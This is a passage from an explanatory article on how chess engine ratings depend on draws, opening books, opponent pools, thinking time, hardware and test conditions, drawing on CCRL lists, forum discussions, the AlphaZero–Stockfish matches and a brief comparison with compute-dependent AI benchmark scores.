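None of these is wrong, but a reader has to know which one a tester used. The larger number is not more precise. NCM gives a margin of error of 13 points for the single-game lead and 43 for the pair lead, so the margin grew by more than the lead did.

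Uri Blass proposed draw-free ratings in the thread *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* (Blass, 2021), arguing that one could define a game in which players start again after a draw. Kaufman replied that this was already called WILO, for wins and losses. In the same thread, the engine author Ed Schröder posted a list calculated this way with Ordo. Stockfish 13 came first with 4098 points, having won 1,157 of its 1,203 decisive games, and Stockfish 11 had 3649.

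Leaving draws out of the ratings removes the compression but discards much of the evidence. Stockfish 13's margin on Schröder's list was 51 points. An engine that wins two games and draws 98 gets the same draw-free score, 100 per cent, as one that wins 98 and draws two, although the second has done far better. The Elo formula can't turn a score of 100 per cent into a finite lead.

### Openings that favour one side

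Testers can also reduce the number of draws by choosing openings that give one side an advantage of about a pawn. The game then begins near the boundary between a draw and a win, so a small difference in skill can decide it. The engines play each opening twice, swapping colours, so that each gets the advantage once.

Suppose engine A is slightly better than engine B. In 100 games from balanced openings, A might win three, lose one and draw 96. It would score 51 out of 100, a lead of about 7 Elo points. In 100 games from unbalanced openings, each engine has the better side 50 times. If A wins 30 of its 50, B wins 22 of its 50 and the rest are drawn, A scores 54 out of 100, a lead of about 28 Elo points. In this invented example, changing only the openings makes the rating gap four times as large.

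Stockfish's developers use openings of this kind because they need to detect very small improvements. Nurnberg's two million games started from a UHO (Unbalanced Human Openings) book. Although the Stockfish versions in those games were almost equal in strength, only half of the sampled positions came from drawn games. According to Stockfish's documentation, the choice of book is an important factor in any Elo difference between top engines.

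Other testers also seem to use openings that favour White. *STC Rating List November 20, 2025* (2025) covers 243,600 games, of which White won 29.4 per cent and Black 6.0 per cent. White therefore won almost five times as often as Black, compared with 1.4 times on CCRL's Blitz list.

Unbalanced openings also change what a match tests. An engine has to convert advantages and defend poor positions that it might never have reached in a normal game, so skill at avoiding such positions counts for less. When Barua asked for a more trustworthy list than CCRL's, Banks said that one alternative had far fewer engines and used openings that greatly favoured one side.

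Scoring by pairs is useful for unbalanced openings because it accounts for the connection between the two games. If the favoured side wins both games, each engine has one win, so the pair is tied and shows no difference between them. Bayeselo treats the two games as independent. The forum member Michel pointed out that in a match between two engines, its ratings would still be correct but its error margins would be too large.

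### What happened to Stockfish's gains

Stockfish's developers announce how much each release has gained in their own tests. These gains have stayed large, and few of the points turn up on CCRL:

| Release | Tested against | Announced gain | Pairs won for each pair lost | Change on CCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 | 15 | up to 50 | up to 12 | no comparison |
| Stockfish 17 | 16 | up to 46 | up to 4.5 | 0 from a June 2023 version (40/15) |
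| Stockfish 17.1 | 17 | up to 20 | nearly 2 | no comparison |
| Stockfish 18 | 17 | up to 46 | 4 | +12 to +22 from 17.1 (Fischer random) |
| Stockfish 19 | 18 | up to 44 | more than 3 | testing began in September 2026 |

The 40/15 list shows the contrast most clearly. In September 2024, Barua complained that Stockfish 16.1 and 17 were both rated below a development version from June 2023, the month Stockfish 16 came out. Banks answered that Stockfish 17 still had hundreds of games to play on four processors. More games brought Stockfish 17 level with the older version, but not above it. The margins of error could still hide a real gain of about ten points, but a gain of 46 is very unlikely under CCRL's conditions.

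On the Fischer random list, Stockfish 18's gain over Stockfish 17.1 is closer to what the developers announced. They announced gains over Stockfish 17 of up to 20 points for version 17.1 and up to 46 for version 18, which would put the two versions about 26 points apart. On the list, Stockfish 17.1 had 4081 points in December 2025, and Stockfish 18 was 22 points above that in February 2026 and 12 above it by September. Stockfish's top rivals also draw less in these games, which are faster than those on the 40/15 list and start from shuffled positions.

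Each announced gain is also an "up to" figure, the best of several test results, so the gains can't safely be added together. The gains announced for Stockfish 16, 17, 18 and 19 add up to 186 points over Stockfish 15. But Next Chess Move's build of 1 September 2026, four days older than Stockfish 19, led Stockfish 15 by only 131 points in direct games. Different test conditions may explain part of the difference.

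CCRL's numbers stayed flat while Stockfish improved because the improvement seldom changes the result of a long game from a balanced opening against another strong engine. The developers test under conditions where improvement is easier to see. Progress can also be measured without ratings. According to the Stockfish 17 announcement, users of version 14 could upgrade and get analysis of about the same quality at least six times faster.

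### Is there a ceiling?

The Elo formula sets no maximum rating, but the ratings of real engines may have one. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with best play. If so, a perfect engine starting from a balanced opening could win only if its opponent made a losing mistake. If today's best engines drew 98 of 100 games against it, it would be rated no more than 7 Elo points above them, even if it played much better.

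Kaufman thought in 2023 that engines might already be very near the maximum rating possible under CCRL's method at the time, but that there might be considerable room left if the ratings were calculated with Ordo. If so, part of the apparent ceiling came from the rating program. Edmund extended the trend in CCRL's older games to an imaginary rating of 8000 and got 94.5 per cent draws, 4 per cent wins for White and 1.5 per cent for Black. Such a long extrapolation is little more than a guess. Another member of the same thread thought, from the same data, that the draw rate was levelling off at about 42 per cent, but today's top engines draw far more often than that.

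Unbalanced openings raise the ceiling but don't remove it. With best play, every starting position is either a win for one side or a draw. If two perfect engines played a position twice, swapping colours, they would either win one game each or draw both, so they would tie every pair.

One can reply that a compressed list may still put engines in the right order. If an engine wins more games than it loses against a rival, it is ahead whether or not the draws count. Schröder (2026), in *Diary STC rating list*, reports 3,000 games between a January 2026 build of Stockfish and each of several rivals. Measured from those results, Stockfish's leads were:

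| Opponent | Stockfish's wins | Draws | Losses | Ordinary lead | Draw-free lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 670 | 2,074 | 256 | 48 | 167 |
| PlentyChess | 690 | 2,076 | 234 | 53 | 188 |
| Obsidian | 809 | 2,006 | 185 | 73 | 256 |

The order is the same in both columns, and the proportions hardly change, because the draw rate was close to 69 per cent in all three matches. In Stockfish's announcements, sorting the five releases by Elo gain gives the same order as sorting them by the ratio of pairs won to pairs lost, except that versions 17 and 18 tie on Elo. The gaps between releases depend more on the measure. Version 16 gained slightly more Elo than version 18, but its ratio of pairs won to pairs lost was three times as high.

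Counting game pairs instead of single games can also change the order of the engines. If one engine wins a pair 2–0 and loses two others by 1.5 to 0.5, the score is 3–3 in single games, but that engine loses by two pairs to one. Such reversals need very close matches and 2–0 pairs, and only three of Next Chess Move's 250 pairs ended 2–0.

The greater difficulty is that draws increase the number of games needed to tell which engine is stronger. They reduce both the random variation in a match score and the score gap between the engines, but they reduce the gap faster. If the stronger engine wins the same share of decisive games, a draw rate of 90 per cent requires about seven and a half times as many games as a rate of 25 per cent. Stockfish's developers say that accurate measurements at the top typically need tens of thousands of games, but Stockfish 17's rating on the 40/15 list was based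 on 1,524.

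## How much does a rating depend on the opponents?

CCRL's testers decide which engines play each other, and their choices can change a rating even when no engine has an unusually good or bad run. Stockfish's documentation warns that the pool of opponents has a large effect on Elo, and that ratings from different pools are hard to compare, especially when a pool includes weaker engines of a different kind. Changing the pool can shift the zero point of the ratings and also change the gaps between engines.

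### Three players, five schedules

Suppose A scores 76 per cent against B, and B scores 76 per cent against C. Each score is a lead of 200 points, so the Elo formula puts A 400 points above C and predicts that A will score 91 per cent against C. But when they play, A scores only 80 per cent, which is a lead of 241. Nobody would dispute the order of the three, since A beats both of the others and B beats C. (Circular results, in which C would beat A, are a separate problem.) The formula simply doesn't fit these scores, and the rating gap between A and C then depends on how often they meet:

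| Games between A and C | Rating gap between A and C |
|---|---|
| None | 400 |
| One tenth as many as in each other pairing | 382 |
| As many as in each other pairing | 306 |
| Ten times as many as in each other pairing | 250 |
| A and C play only each other | 241 |

The gap changes because a whole-database fit matches each player's total score rather than the result of each match. If every pair plays 100 games, A scores 76 points against B and 80 against C, for a total of 156 out of 200. The fit puts A 153 rating points above B, and B 153 above C. From those ratings, the formula predicts that A will score 71 against B and 85 against C. These predictions add up to the correct total, but each is off by about five points. Each extra game between A and C gives the 80 per cent score more weight and moves the gap between them towards 241 rating points.

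Playing more games doesn't remove the effect of the schedule. A million games on each of the five schedules would shrink the error margins almost to nothing, but the five ratings would still differ. The margins printed on a rating list don't include this effect.

If A had scored 91 per cent against C, every schedule that links the two would have put them 400 points apart. The schedule affects the gap only to the extent that the formula mispredicts scores, and in real lists its errors are usually smaller than in this invented example. Because CCRL discourages matches between engines more than about 400 points apart, the large gaps on its lists are mostly sums of smaller ones, like the 400-point gap in the first row of the table.

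Peter Berger, a member of TalkChess, suspects that such sums come out too large. He occasionally plays the latest versions of Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero against Crafty, the old engine that CCRL once used as its benchmark, from the standard starting position at a long time control. He wrote in De Billoëz's thread that Crafty always gets at least one draw in about ten games, although it is so much weaker that this should almost never happen. One draw and nine losses would put the stronger engine 512 points ahead. Berger gave no full results, so this evidence is anecdotal. He thought that developers rarely test their engines against weak opponents, and that the engines would win these games if they were tested that way.

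### Stockfish against itself

John Kominek ran an experiment on 1 January 2023 that produced a far larger distortion, and described it in De Billoëz's thread three years later. The experiment compared versions of Stockfish at different search budgets, repeatedly doubling the number of positions, or nodes, that the engine could examine before each move.

All versions played each other at all budgets up to 2^18 (about 262,000) nodes, except where two entries were more than about 1,000 rating points apart. Some entries played tens of thousands of games. Kominek set the zero point by giving the engine Gaviota 1.0 its rating from CCRL's 40/15 list.

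Above 2^18 nodes, each version played only against itself with different node budgets. For example, Stockfish 15 with 2^22 nodes played Stockfish 15 with 2^18 to 2^21 nodes, and with 2^23 and 2^24. The budgets went up to 2^29, or about 537 million nodes. Kominek recalls that an entry at the very top might have had a single match, of 648 games, against the same version with half the budget.

The ratings of Stockfish 10 and 11 rose past 4000 and showed no clear sign of levelling off. Those of versions 12 to 15.1 rose more slowly, converged and levelled off near 3600. Kominek had no doubt that Stockfish 10 would lose badly to Stockfish 15.1 if both had the largest budget, although the ratings imply the opposite and Kominek had not played that match. Stockfish 10 also had a higher rating than Stockfish 11, but when Kominek later had them play each other at 2^29 nodes, Stockfish 11 scored 55.6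 per cent.

Kominek's explanation starts with Stockfish 12, which began using a neural network to judge positions. Earlier versions used hand-written rules. The games began from the 324 starting positions of Chess324, a shuffled variant of chess. From some of these positions, the newer versions could always hold a draw, however much time the opponent had, which limited how far a copy with more time could pull ahead. Stockfish 10 and 11 could not hold these draws, so copies with more time kept punishing the mistakes of copies with less.

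The ratings at large budgets therefore measured how decisively a version beat the same version on a smaller budget. This is nearly the opposite of what a reader would want to know, because a version that already plays well on a small budget has little to gain from a larger one and so gets a lower rating.

Stockfish 11's later results show the same effect within one set of ratings. With 2^29 nodes it scored 56.4 per cent against itself with 2^28, which is a lead of 45 points. But by then the database also included games between different versions at large budgets, and the fit to all the games rated Stockfish 11 at 3809 with 2^29 nodes, only 15 points higher than with 2^28. Doubling the budget evidently helped it much more against its own copy than against the rest of the field. If each of the eleven doublings from 2^18 to 2^29 were like this last one, the total gain would be about 490 points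 in self-play and about 170 against the wider field.

Kominek concluded that a tester should keep as many links as possible between different versions, both stronger and weaker. Kominek warned that without these links, the ratings can have systematic errors that "dwarf the error bar estimates".

Developers who test each release only against the one before it build a chain of this kind, with one link per release. A gain over the previous version need not carry over in full to other opponents. In Modern Times' *Chess324 Top 15 Round-Robin*, a tournament in which every engine plays every other, Stockfish 18 took the place of Stockfish 17.1 and played the same number of games against a field of the same average strength:

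| Version | Wins | Draws | Losses | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 17.1 | 1,355 | 1,934 | 111 | 3859 |
| Stockfish 18 | 1,429 | 1,910 | 61 | 3874 |

Stockfish 18 lost just over half as many games as its predecessor, but its rating was only 15 points higher. Stockfish's developers announced gains that would put the two versions about 26 points apart. The opponents, openings and time controls all differed, so the opponents may account for only part of the shortfall.

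### CCRL starts a list again

CCRL restarted its Chess324 list in 2026, which allows a comparison between two pools. Stefan Pohl Computer Chess' *CCRL Chess324 xxl Ratinglist* explains that in this variant kings and rooks start on their usual squares and the other pieces change places. Each side has 18 possible arrangements, which gives 324 starting positions (18 × 18).

The old list, which Banks posted in December 2025, covered 126,407 games by 69 programs. In Banks's *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (20th June)*, Chess324 testing seemed to have stalled. Two weeks later, Banks's *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (3rd July)* reported that the tester Basti Dangca was restarting the list from scratch with 18 strong engines. By September it had 26. Four engines appear on both the old and the new list in the same version:

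| Engine | October 2025 | September 2026 | Change | Average opponent, 2025 | Average opponent, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsidian 16 | 3793 ± 7 | 3766 ± 5 | −27 | 25 points weaker | 2 points weaker |
| Clover 9.1 | 3760 ± 9 | 3747 ± 5 | −13 | 25 points stronger | 25 points stronger |
| Integral 7 | 3750 ± 9 | 3725 ± 5 | −25 | 31 points stronger | 36 points stronger |
| Dragon 3.3 | 3736 ± 5 | 3734 ± 5 | −2 | 57 points weaker | 37 points stronger |

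Obsidian's lead over Dragon fell from 57 points to 32, and Integral went from 14 points above Dragon to 9 below it. Both changes are about twice what luck in the games would normally produce. A new zero point could have lowered all four ratings, but it would have lowered them by the same amount and left the gaps between them unchanged.

Ratings are also more compressed on the new list, so the same lead in points goes with a higher score. On the old list, Reckless 0.8.0 scored 60.9 per cent against opponents that were 72 points weaker on average. On the new list, Stockfish 18 had the same average lead but scored 63.4 per cent. This is probably partly because the engines on the new list are closer in strength and so draw more often, and Bayeselo counts draws double. In an earlier tournament, Modern Times' *Chess324 Tournament (Completed)*, the ratings also moved closer together and the draw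 rate rose from 53 to 55.6 per cent as stronger engines replaced weaker ones.

But compression doesn't explain everything. Undoing it would widen Obsidian's lead over Dragon from 32 points to about 42, which is still less than the old 57. Compression also can't put Dragon ahead of Integral, because it narrows gaps without reversing them.

The change of opponents is a plausible explanation. Dragon had played many games against much weaker engines on the old list, and it met mostly stronger ones on the new list. If strong engines beat weak ones by less than the formula predicts, as A did against C, those old games would have held Dragon's rating down. Dragon's opponents also changed more than any other engine's, and it benefited most from the restart.

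But the test conditions may have changed too. Engines on the old list had one minute each plus 0.6 seconds a move, on a Ryzen 5 3500U laptop processor. Banks mentioned no change in posts about the restart, but didn't give the new list's time control or processor. A different time control could favour Dragon over Integral even if the opponents had stayed the same. With only four engines to compare, the restart is suggestive evidence at best.

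CCRL kept the old games in its Fischer random list, which makes that list a useful comparison. Clover's lead over Dragon there was 33 points in December and 32 in September, while on Chess324 it fell from 24 to 13. That fall is within the margins of error, though, and Banks did not show Obsidian or Integral for Fischer random chess.

### When the opponents hardly matter

Adding engines to an existing list has had much less effect on ratings than starting again. On the new Chess324 list in Banks's *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (18th July)*, Obsidian already had 3765 points and Dragon 3733. By September the testers had added four engines and a newer version of a fifth. The other 21 engines were unchanged, and none of their ratings had moved by more than two points. Most of their games were also the same, which helps keep their ratings steady.

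The old list had been through a larger expansion, from 15 engines at an early stage, which Dangca listed in *CCRL Chess 324 recreational*, to 69 in October 2025. Six of the original 15 were still there in the same versions, and all six had lost between 21 and 34 points. Most of this was a shift of the whole list. No gap between any two of the six had changed by more than 13 points, which luck could explain. Still, anyone who followed only Dragon's rating would have seen it fall from 3766 to 3736 and then, after the restart, to 3734, although the program was the same throughout.

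A test by the developer of the engine Facón is better evidence that opponents can matter little. The developer, who posts as CMCanavessi, described it in the thread *New engine releases & news H1 2026*, which Bhagyanath (2026) started. Facón 1.5 played two gauntlets of 1,040 games each, one against a weak field and one against a strong field:

| Field | Average rating of opponents | Facón's score | Facón's rating from these games |
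|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | about 2310 | 77.0% | about 2550 |
| Strong | about 2680 | 33.2% | about 2545 |

The developer calculated these ratings with Ordo, which compares Facón with each opponent separately. Using the opponents' average rating instead gives a worse match. A score of 77 per cent is a lead of 210 points, which would put Facón at 2520, and a score of 33.2 per cent is a deficit of 121, which would put it at 2559. Averaging is inaccurate when opponents vary widely in strength, because a player who already wins nearly every game scores little more against even weaker opponents. This brings the average score closer to 50 per cent and makes the gap look smaller than it is.

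The agreement to within five points was partly luck, because with 1,040 games chance could easily move either rating by about 20 points. But the two fields were 370 points apart, so a serious misfit would have shown. In the three-player example, B is 200 points above C. If C's rating is 3000, A's games against B alone would give A a rating of 3400, and its games against C alone would give 3241. Those ratings differ by about 160 points, even though B and C are much closer together than Facón's two fields.

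Unlike the Stockfish versions in Kominek's experiment, Facón played other developers' engines, some stronger and some weaker than itself, at a level where draws are much less common than among the top engines. The result is good evidence that one number can describe an engine rated about 2550 across a wide range of opponents, but it is weaker evidence about engines near 3800.

The same release allows a comparison between self-play and outside opponents. The developer fixed an error that had kept Facón from considering its king's safety in the middlegame, and the fix gained 224 points in self-play. Against other engines, the whole release gained about 220 points over version 1.4. The release contained several other improvements, so one might have expected it to gain more than the fix alone.

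### First place

At the top of the lists, even small effects can decide the order. In September 2026 Banks's two lists for shuffled chess had different leaders:

| List | Engine | Rating | Score | Average rating of opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer random | Reckless 0.9.0 | 4101 ± 8 | 61.1% | 4033 |
| Fischer random | Stockfish 18 | 4093 ± 9 | 57.6% | 4048 |
| Chess324 | Stockfish 18 | 3829 ± 5 | 63.4% | 3757 |
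| Chess324 | Reckless 0.9.0 | 3822 ± 5 | 61.9% | 3757 |

On Chess324, Stockfish and Reckless met opponents of the same average strength over almost the same number of games, so their scores can be compared directly. On the Fischer random list, Stockfish's opponents were 15 points stronger on average. The rating calculation adjusts for this, but the adjustment is only as accurate as the Elo formula is for those pairings, and an error of a few points would be enough to reverse the two engines' order. Chance alone could also reverse it, because their error ranges overlap on both lists. The lists also use different starting positions, so Reckless may be better suited to Fischer random chess.

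Torch was also among the leaders on the old Chess324 list, with 3853 points, eight more than third-placed Stockfish 17.1. Stockfish's opponents there were on average 78 points weaker than Torch's. Since the restart, the leading engines have played nearly equal schedules, and Stockfish 18 is 24 points ahead of Torch. Part of Stockfish's gain on Torch must come from its new version, and Torch's build also changed.

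Direct matches remove the influence of other opponents, but they need a great many games. In Uski's *Reckless 0.8 in FRC chess*, Stockfish 17.1 beat Reckless 0.8 by 16 wins to 14 in a Fischer random match, with 170 draws. That result gives Stockfish a lead of 3.5 rating points, close to its four-point lead on CCRL's list in December 2025. But the match's margin of error was nearly 19 points either way, so the result is also consistent with a list that puts Reckless ahead.

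On CEGT's 40/20 list, which uses ordinary chess, Stockfish 18 was rated 3612 ± 11 in Schüle's February 2026 update, and Reckless 0.9.0 entered with the same rating and margin in the March update. Stockfish is ahead of Reckless on one of these three lists, behind on another and level on the third. The largest gap between the two engines is eight points, about a third of the 23 points by which Integral and Dragon moved relative to each other when CCRL restarted its list.

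## How do thinking time, hardware and starting positions alter a rating?

Stockfish 17.1 has a different rating on each of CCRL's lists, and the highest is nearly 500 points above the lowest:

| CCRL list | Date | Rating | Seconds per move | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer random | December 2025 | 4081 ± 10 | 3 | not stated |
| Chess324 | October 2025 | 3845 ± 6 | 1.6 | not stated |
| Double Fischer random | November 2025 | 3797 ± 17 | 0.8 | not stated |
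| Blitz | May 2026 | 3792 ± 10 | 3 | 8 |
| 40/15 | January 2026 | about 3600 | 22.5 | not stated |

The seconds per move are averages for a game of 60 moves. Banks posted the ratings for the three shuffled variants, and the blitz rating is from CCRL's list. A forum user gave the round figure of 3600 in the thread that De Billoëz started. It may be a little low, since the previous version, Stockfish 17, was rated 3642 on four processors.

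In Fischer random chess, both sides start with the same arrangement, chosen from 960. In double Fischer random, each side's arrangement is chosen separately, which allows 921,600 starting positions (960 × 960), compared with 324 in Chess324. The other two lists use ordinary chess.

These ratings can't be compared directly across lists because each list has its own zero point. Thinking time can't explain the 289-point gap between the Fischer random and blitz lists, because engines get about three seconds a move on both. A better engine can also get a lower rating after a list is restarted. When CCRL restarted its Chess324 list, Stockfish 18 had 3829 points, 16 fewer than Stockfish 17.1 had on the old list.

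Gaps between engines on the same list can be compared with gaps on another. These are Stockfish 17.1's leads over four engines that appear in the same version on three of the lists:

| Opponent | Fischer random | Chess324 | Blitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon 3.3 | 89 | 109 | 29 |
| RubiChess 20240817 | 166 | 157 | 57 |
| Altair 7.0.0 | 305 | 323 | 152 |
| Wasp 7.00 | 369 | 414 | 212 |

The blitz leads are between a third and three fifths of the Fischer random leads. All five engines had eight processors on the blitz list, so none had a hardware advantage there. Ordinary openings are easier to draw than shuffled positions, and eight processors let the weaker engine defend better, but the lists don't show how much each contributes to the smaller leads.

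### More time, smaller gaps

John Kominek told De Billoëz that blitz simply makes differences between engines easier to see.

Kominek measured the lead of newer Stockfish versions over Stockfish 10 by fixing the number of positions an engine could search per move, which removes the computer's speed from the comparison. For Stockfish 12 and later versions, the lead was largest at between 2^14 and 2^18 positions a move, or roughly 16,000 to 262,000. Stockfish searches about a million positions a second on one modern processor core, so even CCRL's blitz games are well past this peak. Kominek estimated that engines on the powerful machines used in computer championships search about 2 billion positions a move in blitz and 137 billion at classical time controls.

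Beyond the peak, more time mostly helps the weaker engine turn losses into draws, by finding defences it would have missed in a faster game. Older CCRL figures in the Chessprogramming wiki fit this explanation. Draws made up 31.0 per cent of games at 40 moves in 4 minutes and 37.2 per cent at 40 moves in 40 minutes.

The effect was strong in an older experiment by Stockfish's developers, who matched the program on eight processor threads against itself on one. With 10 seconds a game plus 0.1 seconds a move, eight threads led by 327 rating points and a quarter of the games were draws. With six times as much time, the lead was 179 points and just over half were draws. The eight-thread version won 99 per cent of the decisive games at both speeds, so the lead shrank almost entirely because more games were drawn. In the discussion that Blass started, Larry Kaufman said that ratings based only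 on wins and losses don't move closer together when engines get more time, and thought they might even spread further apart.

Gaps also narrow at extremely short thinking times, below the time at which Kominek's gap peaks. Both engines then make many mistakes, but neither searches far enough to exploit them, so the better engine misses most of its chances even though it gets more than it would in a slower game.

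Longer games can shrink the rating gap between two engines even as the weaker one needs a larger time advantage to match the stronger. Stockfish's developers compared versions 17 and 14 at two time controls. With ordinary openings and equal time, version 17's lead fell from 108 points at 10 seconds a game to 72 at 60 seconds. But the time version 14 needed to match version 17 rose from about six times as much to about 16 times as much. The second figure is an extrapolation, since the largest handicap they tested was eight times.

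### What a doubling is worth

The same matches give a value for doubling the thinking time. Version 14 played with the same time as version 17 and then with up to eight times as much, which is three doublings:

| Time per game for version 17 | Openings | Version 17's lead at equal time | Lead when version 14 has eight times as much | Average value of a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s + 0.1 s a move | ordinary | 108 | −15 | 41 |
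| 10 s + 0.1 s a move | unbalanced | 165 | −18 | 61 |
| 60 s + 0.6 s a move | ordinary | 72 | 7 | 21 |
| 60 s + 0.6 s a move | unbalanced | 164 | 46 | 39 |

A doubling was therefore worth from 21 to 61 points for the same two programs. It was worth less in slower games, and less with ordinary openings than with unbalanced ones, which produce fewer draws. Each row also averages gains that shrank with successive doublings. In the slower games with ordinary openings, for example, version 14 gained about 26 points from each of the first two doublings and 12 from the third.

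Adding processors raises a rating less than increasing the time by the same factor, because some of the processors' work overlaps. In the older self-play tests at 60 seconds a game, multiplying the time by eight added 218 points (73 per doubling), while using eight threads added 179 (60 per doubling). These gains are much larger than those in the table, partly because self-play can exaggerate gains and partly because older versions benefited more from time. In another of the developers' tests, a 20 per cent difference in time made a difference of about 40 points for Stockfish 11 but only about 25 for Stockfish 15.

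This matters for CCRL's blitz list, which ranks engines with different numbers of processors together. Nine of the top ten entries used eight processors. The other, Reckless 0.9.0, has no processor label and so presumably used one. It had 3766 points, 26 fewer than Stockfish. Reckless would be ahead if eight processors gained it even half of the 64 points that version 14 gained from eight times the thinking time at the slower speed with ordinary openings. This estimate is rough, and Reckless might use extra processors less well, but Stockfish's first place is still only weak evidence that it is the strongest engine on equal hardware.

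An engine's settings also affect its rating. Stockfish can show its user several good moves instead of one, but this takes search time. At 60 seconds a game, asking Stockfish 15.1 for two moves lowered its strength by 97 points, and asking for five lowered it by 235. Someone who analyses games this way is using a considerably weaker engine than the one on the rating list. Endgame tablebases, which store the correct result of every position with few pieces, have become less important. They added about 16 points to Stockfish 10 in fast games and fewer than 3 to Stockfish 15.

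The blitz list also began changing its time control in January 2020, from 40 moves in two minutes to the present one, according to Ferdy in *CCRL Blitz conditions*. For a while the list combined games played at both time controls, and some engines had played at both. After CCRL renamed its main list 40/15, a member of the group predicted in *CCRL adapted TC to current hardware* that they would soon have to rename it again.

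Kominek suggested linking the blitz and 40/15 lists by having engines play each other across the two time controls, but said that CCRL's testers had shown no interest. Similarly, when the Swedish Chess Computer Association bought faster computers, it used to have programs on the old machines play programs on the new ones, so that both belonged to one pool and the ratings reflected the difference in speed.

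### Starting positions

Shuffled chess tests partly different skills. Stockfish's developers added Fischer random positions to the training data for version 15.1, and the engine gained most in Fischer random variants, with up to 50 points in double Fischer random. An engine trained only on ordinary chess may match a rival at ordinary chess and still rank below it on the shuffled lists.

Even in ordinary chess, the choice of opening book can change the rating gap between two engines by more than 100 points. Stockfish's developers ran the same tournament of versions 7 to 15 with three books. Version 15 finished 661 points ahead of version 7 with three-move openings, 628 ahead with unbalanced openings, and 555 ahead with eight-move openings. With a longer book, the engines choose fewer of their own moves, so the better one has fewer chances to show its strength, though the books also differ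 in which openings they contain.

A bad line in the opening book can decide a game before either engine has chosen a move. In *ShahChess no. 1 on CCRL?*, Uri Blass looked at a September 2024 game that Stockfish 17 lost to Stockfish 16.1. Black's fifth move came from the book, and Blass considered it a blunder and couldn't understand why the book contained it. The effect of a bad line evens out if the engines play the opening again with colours swapped.

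### AlphaZero against Stockfish

The best-known dispute about test conditions began in December 2017, when Google's AI laboratory DeepMind reported that its program AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish 8. AlphaZero was given only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself for nine hours, reaching Stockfish's level after about four.

The two programs ran on different hardware. AlphaZero used four TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks, and searched about 80,000 positions a second. Stockfish used 64 processor threads and searched about 70 million. Each program had exactly one minute per move.

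Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, called the match conditions strange. Stockfish normally spends extra time on the moves that need it, which it couldn't do with a fixed minute per move. The version used was a year old and ran on far more threads than its developers had properly tested. It also had only one gigabyte for its hash table, the memory in which an engine stores positions it has already analysed. Other critics complained that Stockfish had no opening book.

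The memory objection was serious. A one-gigabyte table had room for about 100 million positions, so Stockfish probably filled it within seconds. The developers later measured how much a small table weakened Stockfish 15.1. It played as well as usual while the table was less than about 30 per cent full on average, but with the smallest tables, which were more than 90 per cent full, it lost 48 points at one minute a game and 95 at four minutes. Those tests used different hardware and a much newer version, so we can't infer from them how many points Stockfish lost because of the small table in 2017.

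DeepMind published a rematch in the journal *Science* in December 2018. Stockfish 8 now had 44 processor cores, 32 gigabytes for its hash table and endgame tablebases, and each side had three hours plus 15 seconds a move. DeepMind copied these settings from the final of a 2016 computer championship. AlphaZero won again, by a smaller margin:

| Match | AlphaZero's wins | Draws | Losses | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
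| 2017, normal starting position | 28 | 72 | 0 | 100 |
| 2017, twelve popular openings | 290 | 886 | 24 | 78 |
| 2018, longer games | 155 | 839 | 6 | 52 |

Luck is unlikely to explain the gap's fall from 100 points to 52. Romstad had predicted more draws under normal conditions, and the share of draws rose from 72 to 84 per cent. DeepMind gave Stockfish better settings and lengthened the games at the same time, and each change may account for part of that rise. The longer games would have narrowed the gap even without the better settings.

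The rematch dealt with most of the objections. AlphaZero also beat a January 2018 development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book. The difference in hardware remained an objection. There is no agreed way to say how many processor cores equal one TPU, so equal thinking time did not mean equal computation.

In DeepMind's time-odds games, AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, and Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as much time as AlphaZero. So with equal computing power, AlphaZero was the better player if its hardware was ten times as powerful as Stockfish's, but Stockfish was better if the ratio was 30.

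The results of these matches apply only to the versions that played. When Stockfish's team announced Stockfish 11, it said this version was 150 points stronger than the one that had lost to AlphaZero. This does not show that Stockfish had overtaken AlphaZero, whose lead had been 52 or 100 points, because the 150 points came from games between versions of Stockfish under other conditions. DeepMind never released AlphaZero for anyone to test.

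Leela Chess Zero, an open program that volunteers built on the same principles, shows how much such a program can depend on hardware. On CCRL's Fischer random list of December 2025, Leela ran on an ordinary processor and ranked 45th with 3466 points. By September 2026, Banks listed a newer version running on a graphics card. It had 4080 points and shared fourth place, 13 points behind Stockfish 18. It also used a different neural network, so the hardware accounts for only part of the rise.

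### Ratings and computing budgets

A rating applies to a program running on particular hardware with a particular amount of time. With little enough computing time, even a top engine is no stronger than a person. Stockfish's team estimated that version 11 on four processor cores would be about level with the human world champion if it had a thousandth of the champion's time. If the champion took three minutes over a move, Stockfish would get less than a fifth of a second. Nobody has tested this in a match, but the estimate is more informative than subtracting a human rating from an engine rating.

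A rating accounts for the thinking time and hardware an engine uses during games, but not the computation it needed to become that strong. AlphaZero's nine hours of training used about 5,000 TPUs to generate games, more than a thousand times as many as it used to play Stockfish. Stockfish's volunteers had used more than 20,900 years of processor time on test games by November 2026.

Scores for frontier AI models also depend on computing budgets. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The model scored 75.7 per cent within the foundation's cost limit and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much computing. The version OpenAI released the following April let users choose how much effort the model spent on an answer. It scored 41 per cent at low effort and 53 per cent at medium.

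## Can one number rank players who beat each other in a circle?

Suppose A scores 70 per cent against B, B scores 70 per cent against C, and C scores 70 per cent against A. This circle of results, as in rock-paper-scissors, is called intransitivity. If every pair plays 100 games, each player finishes with 100 points out of 200, so fitting ratings to the whole database gives all three the same rating. The Elo formula then predicts 50 per cent in every pairing, which is wrong by 20 percentage points each time, and more games would not correct the error.

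The equal ratings are at least fair, since no player is better overall. But suppose someone adds an exact copy of B, and all four players meet equally often. A now has two opponents that it usually beats and one that it usually loses to, while C has the reverse:

| Player | Points from 300 games | Rating relative to B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 170 | +35 |
| B and its copy | 150 each | 0 |
| C | 130 | −35 |

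A is now 70 points above C, so the formula predicts that A will score 60 per cent against C, but A still scores 30 per cent. With ten Bs in the pool, A would be 218 points above C, although no player's skill would have changed.

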